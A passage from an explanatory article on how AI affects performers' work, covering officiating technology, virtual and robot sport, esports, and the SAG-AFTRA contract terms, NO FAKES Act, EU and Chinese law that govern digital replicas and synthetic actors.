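| South Korean baseball, since 2024 | Every ball and strike | The umpire stays but only announces the call |
| Major League Baseball, since 2026 | Only challenged pitches | The umpire stays and still calls every pitch |

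Major League Baseball kept human umpires calling pitches partly for entertainment. Catchers still try to make pitches outside the strike zone look like strikes, and a challenge gives the crowd a few seconds of suspense. Wimbledon plays recordings of human voices shouting "out", which spectators are used to hearing. These features keep some of the atmosphere of human officiating, but the recordings provide no work after the recording session.

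Spectators come to watch athletes struggle, but they need a line judge only to find out where the ball landed. A more accurate camera improves a tennis match, even though a faster runner on wheels would ruin a race. Frey and Osborne's 98% probability of computerisation for umpires and referees was therefore about right for line judges, but much too high for officials who also have to calm angry players, judge intent and stop fights.

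Spectators also don't always want more accurate decisions if they slow the game. Football's video assistant referee system has added officials, who sit in a room and review incidents, and the delays annoy fans who can no longer celebrate a goal at once. Swedish clubs, where members hold the majority of votes, have kept the system out of their top league because supporters opposed it. Fans accepted tennis cameras more easily because the cameras call the ball out instantly.

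### Simulated races and robot athletes

The strongest evidence that people might accept sport without athletes comes from betting. Bookmakers offer "virtual" horse races and football matches, in which software draws the action and a random-number generator decides the result. When the 2020 Grand National, Britain's best-known steeplechase, was cancelled because of the pandemic, the broadcaster ITV showed a computer-generated version with the names of the real horses. It peaked at 4.8 million viewers, about half the 9.6 million who had watched the real race in 2019. Bookmakers made a profit of £2.6 million from it, which they gave to health service charities.

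Half the usual audience is a lot for an animated race, but people were shut in at home with almost no live sport to watch, they knew the horses, and the betting was for charity. When the real race returned in 2021, its audience peaked at 8.8 million.

Everyday virtual betting is closer to a slot machine than to sport, since a new race starts every few minutes and nobody follows a horse's career. It can still hurt real jockeys. British bookmakers pay 10% of their gross profits on British racing, above a threshold, into a levy that helps fund prize money. They owe no levy on virtual races, so a gambler who switches to them slightly reduces the sport's income, even if he doesn't prefer software to horses.

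Robot sport has mostly attracted curiosity. In April 2025 Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside the human one, and in August it held a multi-sport games for robots, with tickets priced from 128 to 580 yuan. Crowds laughed when the robots fell over. Cars have been able to outrun people for more than a century and running races survived, so it matters little for athletes' jobs whether robots can outrun them. Machines can hold an audience for longer when viewers know the people behind them. The British television series *Robot Wars* ran for years, showing fights between remote-controlled machines and introducing viewers to the amateur teams who built and drove them.

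### Video games and the competition for time

Competitive video games have drawn more attention than robots ever have. The 2026 Esports World Cup drew more than 237 million hours of viewing across 25 tournaments, 29.5% more than in 2025, and peaked at 2.89 million viewers, according to GamesBeat's *Esports World Cup viewership jumps 37% in 2026* (2026). The organisers claim 440 million hours, according to Insider Gaming's *Esports World Cup Pulled in a Massive 850 Million Viewers in 2026* (2026), so totals depend heavily on who does the counting. A single 2026 tournament in the shooting game Counter-Strike drew 100.3 million hours, according to Esports Radar, about eight times as many as the 2021 chess match.

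People still play competitive video games professionally, though programs could easily replace them. In 2019 OpenAI's system beat the reigning world champions at the strategy game Dota 2, and cheats in Counter-Strike have long used software that aims for them. Organisers ban such software, and audiences keep watching human teams. This is evidence that audiences want to watch humans compete, although competitors in older sports are worse off if their viewers switch to video games.

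Older sports show no sign of collapse. YouTube (2026) says people watch more than 45 billion hours of sport a year on its site, nearly 200 times the independent estimate for the whole Esports World Cup. The football World Cup final in July peaked at over 27 million simultaneous viewers on YouTube alone. YouTube sells advertising around sport, so it has a reason to publish large numbers, and the figures don't show whether those hours came from other sport or from television. They also don't test Trammell's argument about time, because nobody has yet had to choose between a World Cup final and the far better machine-made entertainment he imagines.

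### How far the protection reaches

Chess also shows how few people a large audience can support. Two players share the $2.5 million in Geneva. Most professionals below the elite earn much of their living by teaching, and Chess.com is building an AI coach that will follow each member's games, identify their weaknesses and encourage them. It is also making its bots play more like people. An ordinary grandmaster could lose pupils to AI while the champion's audience grows.

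Minor-league athletes face a similar limit, though their main rivals are famous teams on screen. Nobody will replace a third-division goalkeeper with a robot, but the club still needs local people to buy tickets. The protection against AI extends best to acrobats, live quiz contestants and other performers who might visibly fail. It doesn't extend to film extras or audiobook narrators, because their audiences aren't there to find out whether they will succeed.

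Trammell makes a comparison with horses. People still breed racehorses, he notes, but they breed far fewer horses than when horses were the best means of transport.

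## Can contracts and laws protect performers' work?

Performers' unions bargain with employers and lobby governments for rules on the use of AI. They think audience taste alone won't save many jobs, because producers will replace anyone the audience wouldn't miss unless a contract or law makes them ask permission, pay or hire a person. Chess still has human champions partly because FIDE, its international federation, bans engines from its games. Nobody has the power to ban AI from films or songs in the same way, so the unions seek narrower rules.

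Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*). Bargaining has been faster and more effective than Congress. The union won its first AI terms for film and television in late 2023. Congress has had drafts of a federal law on digital replicas since that year but hasn't passed one.

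### Where the bargaining power comes from

Audience taste still matters to the unions because it gives them bargaining power. A studio can't make a film star's next film without her, and she belongs to the same union as the extras. When they strike together, the studio has to settle on terms that cover everyone. The 2023 strike stopped Hollywood for nearly four months and ended with rules on consent and pay for digital replicas, which SAG-AFTRA called "an important starting point" in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*. Video game performers then struck over AI from 2024 to 2025.

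The musicians who accompanied silent films in cinemas had much less power. Studios needed only a few orchestras to record the music, and audiences came to see the film. Extras would be in a similar position if audiences stopped caring about stars, since no famous actors would be striking alongside them.

### Copies of real performers

SAG-AFTRA members ratified the current film and television contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Members returned only 19.25% of ballots (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*), so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. The contract is with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming companies.

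The contract runs until 30 June 2030, a year longer than usual, because the studios wanted stability. Media City Groove reports that some members thought this was too long when AI is changing so fast. Their concern was reasonable, since ChatGPT did not exist four years before the contract took effect.

The contract requires a performer's consent for two kinds of digital replica. A producer may make one of a performer it has hired, or use one that already exists, such as a scan she commissioned herself. The table lists the main changes from the 2023 contract, based on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

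| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Producer builds a replica from the film's own footage, without a scan | Not spelled out | All the rules for replicas apply |
| Producer uses a replica it did not make | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least a day performer's minimum pay, and residuals (payments for reuse) |
| Producer alters a performance digitally | No new consent if the result stays within what was "scripted" | Only a script the performer had by her last day on the scene counts |
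| Producer uses a replica to dub her into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Producer uses a replica during a strike | No such clause | Forbidden where the use needs consent and she could refuse to work |

The change to "scripted" closes a loophole. Suppose an actress plays a shopkeeper who refuses to sell a gun, and after filming the writers add a line in which she agrees. The studio now needs her permission to make her replica speak that line. Under the old wording, it could have argued that it didn't need to ask because the new page was part of the script.

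The dubbing clause lets the actor on screen refuse to have her voice cloned, but the voice actor who used to dub her can't veto the cloning. A German voice actor, for example, will keep the job only if the star refuses or the studio prefers him.

The strike clause protects the union's bargaining power, because a studio that could keep filming with replicas would have less reason to settle. But the clause covers only replicas, so if the union strikes when the contract expires in 2030, a studio may be able to keep some productions going with AI-generated characters that aren't based on real performers.

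Several smaller clauses limit how producers can make and use digital replicas. Producers need a business reason to ask for a scan, though they don't have to volunteer that reason. They must restrict access to replicas, and they stay responsible for a replica they sell unless the union approves the buyer. They also may not use a child's replica in nude or sexual scenes.

The 2023 contract already barred producers from using replicas of extras to avoid hiring the minimum number of union extras for a day's filming. It gives extras no right to work beyond that minimum.

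### Characters who copy nobody

The 2026 contract defines a "synthetic" as a character made with generative AI that clearly appears to be a human performer, isn't recognisable as any particular one, and fills a role for which the producer hired nobody. Under the 2023 contract, a producer who wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain with it.

In 2026 the union wanted a "Tilly tax", named after the AI actor Tilly Norwood. A producer using a synthetic performer would have had to pay the equivalent of an actor's fee into a fund, making the synthetic cost as much as a human. The studios refused, but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that they agreed to a compromise. They stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", and they accepted a fixed schedule for notice and bargaining. If talks fail, the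 union can go to arbitration, and damages may exceed what an actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but the producer must show that the synthetic performer adds something a replica of a union performer could not. A studio that wants a synthetic performer because a stunt is too dangerous would have to explain why it can't use a replica of a stunt performer, who would have to consent and be paid.

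This is much weaker than the tax. Suppose an actor would cost $5,000 for a part and a synthetic would cost $200. The tax would raise the synthetic's cost to $5,200, so the producer would save nothing by using it. Without the tax, a producer might ignore the rule and estimate that the union has a 50% chance of winning at arbitration. If the damages equal the actor's fee, he can expect to pay $200 plus half of $5,000, or $2,700, which is less than hiring the actor. Hiring the actor would cost less only if he expected to owe more than $9,600 in damages if the union won, nearly twice the fee.

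Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty itself will deter companies from using AI actors. That is plausible for a large studio, which has to bargain with the same union again and can't easily leave a set idle for a month. The Associated Press (2026) reports that union leaders expect the rules to keep the use of AI actors minimal.

Under this definition, however, a character with a human voice is not a synthetic, so a studio could avoid the clause by generating a face and body and hiring one person to speak the lines. The clause also lets producers count replicas as human performance. A union actor whose replica plays a part gets paid, but the part may provide no days on set for her, the extras or anyone else.

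### Training data and micro-dramas

The terms on training AI are much weaker. If a studio sells an outside company a licence to train a publicly available AI system on union performances, it must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the deal, including any payment. The performers get no veto and no guaranteed share. The clause does not apply if the studio trains its own model, licenses the material to an affiliated company, or gives it away. It also doesn't bind an AI company that trains on films without permission.

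Micro-dramas get little protection, although AI has replaced far more actors there than in feature films. For now, pay is negotiable and many of the usual terms do not apply. If an AMPTP company starts making micro-dramas on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to negotiate terms. If the talks fail, it may publish advice for actors negotiating alone.

### Games and advertisements

The 2025 contract that ended the video game performers' strike requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new generated material during a strike. Film actors got a similar protection a year later, so a gain in one contract can serve as a model for the next.

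In November 2026 the union tried a different approach with game developers by making its members easier to hire. A new agreement lets studios use union actors in demos before finding a publisher, according to VGC's *Union actors could appear in early game demos, under new SAG-AFTRA plan* (2026). Studios short of money might otherwise choose synthetic voices at that stage and get used to them.

Under the 2025 commercials contract, producers must give actors 48 hours' notice before a job if they want to make or use a replica (DLA Piper, 2025). Producers can also ask for consent to future advertisements, but they have to describe them reasonably specifically. The advertising industry accepted the contract without a strike, which the union had not achieved in a major negotiation since 2022. TheWrap also describes a Tilly tax as the deterrent to synthetic performers in commercials, so the idea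 that film studios rejected has made some progress elsewhere.

### American law

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so unions also want laws that bind everybody. Their main hope in Washington is the NO FAKES Act, which would give each person a property right in their voice and visual likeness that they could license or defend in court. According to Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, licences would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years during the person's lifetime. That would rule out the perpetual rights that producers in China buy.

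Websites would have to remove unauthorised replicas when somebody complains. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 version lets the person who posted the material contest its removal. That person must sign a notarised statement under penalty of perjury. The site may then restore the material after 14 days unless the complainant sues.

The bill has wide support. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, and S&P Global (2026) lists Hollywood, the record industry and major technology firms among its backers. SAG-AFTRA's open letter endorsing the bill drew 16,000 signatures, equal to about a tenth of the union's membership (Fuster, 2026).

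The main objection to the bill is that it would suppress lawful speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls it another layer of internet censorship (Trendacosta, 2026, *Tell Congress*). A site risks a lawsuit if it leaves up an unlawful replica but loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful parody, so it will tend to delete. The bill exempts some replicas on free-speech grounds, and the new appeal procedure helps a little, but it requires a notary, and few people will go to that trouble to get a parody restored.

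Three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns when the committee approved the bill (Cogent Strategies, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*). One of them, Ted Cruz, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill's lead Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, has also tried to include it in a package that would override some state AI laws (ArcaMax).

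In late November the head of the talent agency CAA was still urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act (Galindo 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it a fourth time.

Until then, performers depend on state law. In 2024, Tennessee extended its likeness protections to cover voices, partly to deal with cloned singing voices. California and New York won't enforce certain contract clauses that let a producer use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the clause is vague and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union representing her. This helps performers with little bargaining power, but only if they know about the rule.

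New York also has the clearest American rule on computer-generated performers. Since June 2026, advertisers who knowingly use one have had to disclose it. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, so it does not help voice artists. Many brands would also spend more than the fine on a one-day shoot with a model, photographer and studio.

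### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act is scheduled to require people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial from August 2026. For obviously artistic or fictional works, a notice that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment is enough. The act's definition of a deepfake covers content resembling existing people, places or events, so it fits a copy of a real star better than an invented performer. The act also requires makers of AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, but viewers may never see that mark.

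China's Civil Code, as written, is stricter than most American law. Since 2021 it has banned making or using a recognisable image of a person without consent, except in limited cases, and it gives voices similar protection. If a licence leaves its duration unclear, either side may end it after reasonable notice. In 2024 a Beijing court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice artist after companies used an AI version of her voice without permission.

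Actors in micro-dramas find these rights hard to use. In March 2026 a blogger who wears traditional Chinese dress discovered that a producer had used his photographs to create the villain of an AI drama. The platform, Hongguo, removed the show and barred the producer from uploading for 15 days, Tang reports. Hongguo said it had since reviewed 15,000 works for improper use of AI and acted against 670. The blogger had to find the copy himself, and the 15,000 works reviewed are a small part of what producers release.

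An actor who signs a licence may not get the chance to read it properly. Dai received a standard agreement from a director who wanted to use her face, and he dismissed her request to read the terms more closely. A lawyer told Tang that one vague clause can allow a face to be used permanently for any purpose. The law may give Dai grounds to challenge such a clause, but hiring a lawyer over a 500-yuan licence would make no financial sense.

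### Who can win an Oscar or a Grammy

Award organisers can refuse to honour AI performances and scripts, but they can't stop anyone from using AI. A synthetic actor can't win an Oscar, and a screenplay must be "human-authored" to qualify, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). Filmmakers may still use AI tools. Adrien Brody won the 2025 best actor Oscar for *The Brutalist*, although software had refined some of his Hungarian dialogue.

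The Recording Academy has restricted Grammys to human creators since 2023. A song that contains AI material can qualify if the human contribution is meaningful.

These rules give studios a reason to keep human leads and writers in films they hope will win awards. They offer little protection to extras, because a film with an AI-generated crowd can still compete, and none to micro-drama actors.

### Where the rules run out

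Consent rules stop a producer from copying an actress without her permission, but he can still use an AI-generated performer to play her part. The rules may even encourage this, because he now has to pay for a replica, while an invented face can be free. In China, likeness law creates some demand for licences to real faces, but unknown performers earn very little from it.

Union contracts don't bind the companies that made more than 120,000 AI micro-dramas in three months, or a shop owner who generates an advertisement with AI. If those producers take viewers from the studios, union members can lose work even if every studio follows its contract.

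A right to refuse also does little to protect somebody who needs the money. A SAG-AFTRA member whose existing replica appears in a film must now get at least a day performer's minimum of nearly $1,300, about 17 times what the director offered Dai for a whole year. Both performers were free to say no, so the difference comes from the union's minimum price.

Performers can refuse digital scanning more effectively as a group, because a whole cast can hold up a production, while a single extra who refuses will probably lose the job to one who accepts. In December 2025, members of the British actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly to refuse scanning, in a ballot meant to test support for industrial action.

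Labels help performers only if viewers choose differently after reading them, and most experiments with real money suggest that few will.

### Why studios and AI companies resist

Two people at the studios told TheWrap that the Tilly tax was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long disliked writing rules for a technology before it is clear how they will use it, and that reluctance helped cause the 2023 strike. Their concern is fair because a badly drafted rule would bind studios for four years. But performers have the most power to win a rule while studios still need them.

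Cost is another reason, because a studio that paid a full fee for every invented character would be competing with producers outside the contract who pay no such fee.

Technology companies have been more willing to accept likeness laws than limits on training. They would probably prefer a single federal law to different rules in each state, and with a procedure for removing replicas, they would know how to avoid being sued. AI companies argue in American courts that copyright law lets them train models on published works without permission because a model produces something new.

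According to Montañez Romero (2026) in *La IA divide a Hollywood*, Crabtree-Ireland objects that companies often train their models on artists' work without consent or pay. Payment for training would cover the invented characters that likeness law misses, because a character that copies nobody's face may still depend on thousands of recorded performances. But it would not replace many wages. If AI companies paid $100 million a year and the union divided it equally among its roughly 160,000 members, each would get $625 a year.
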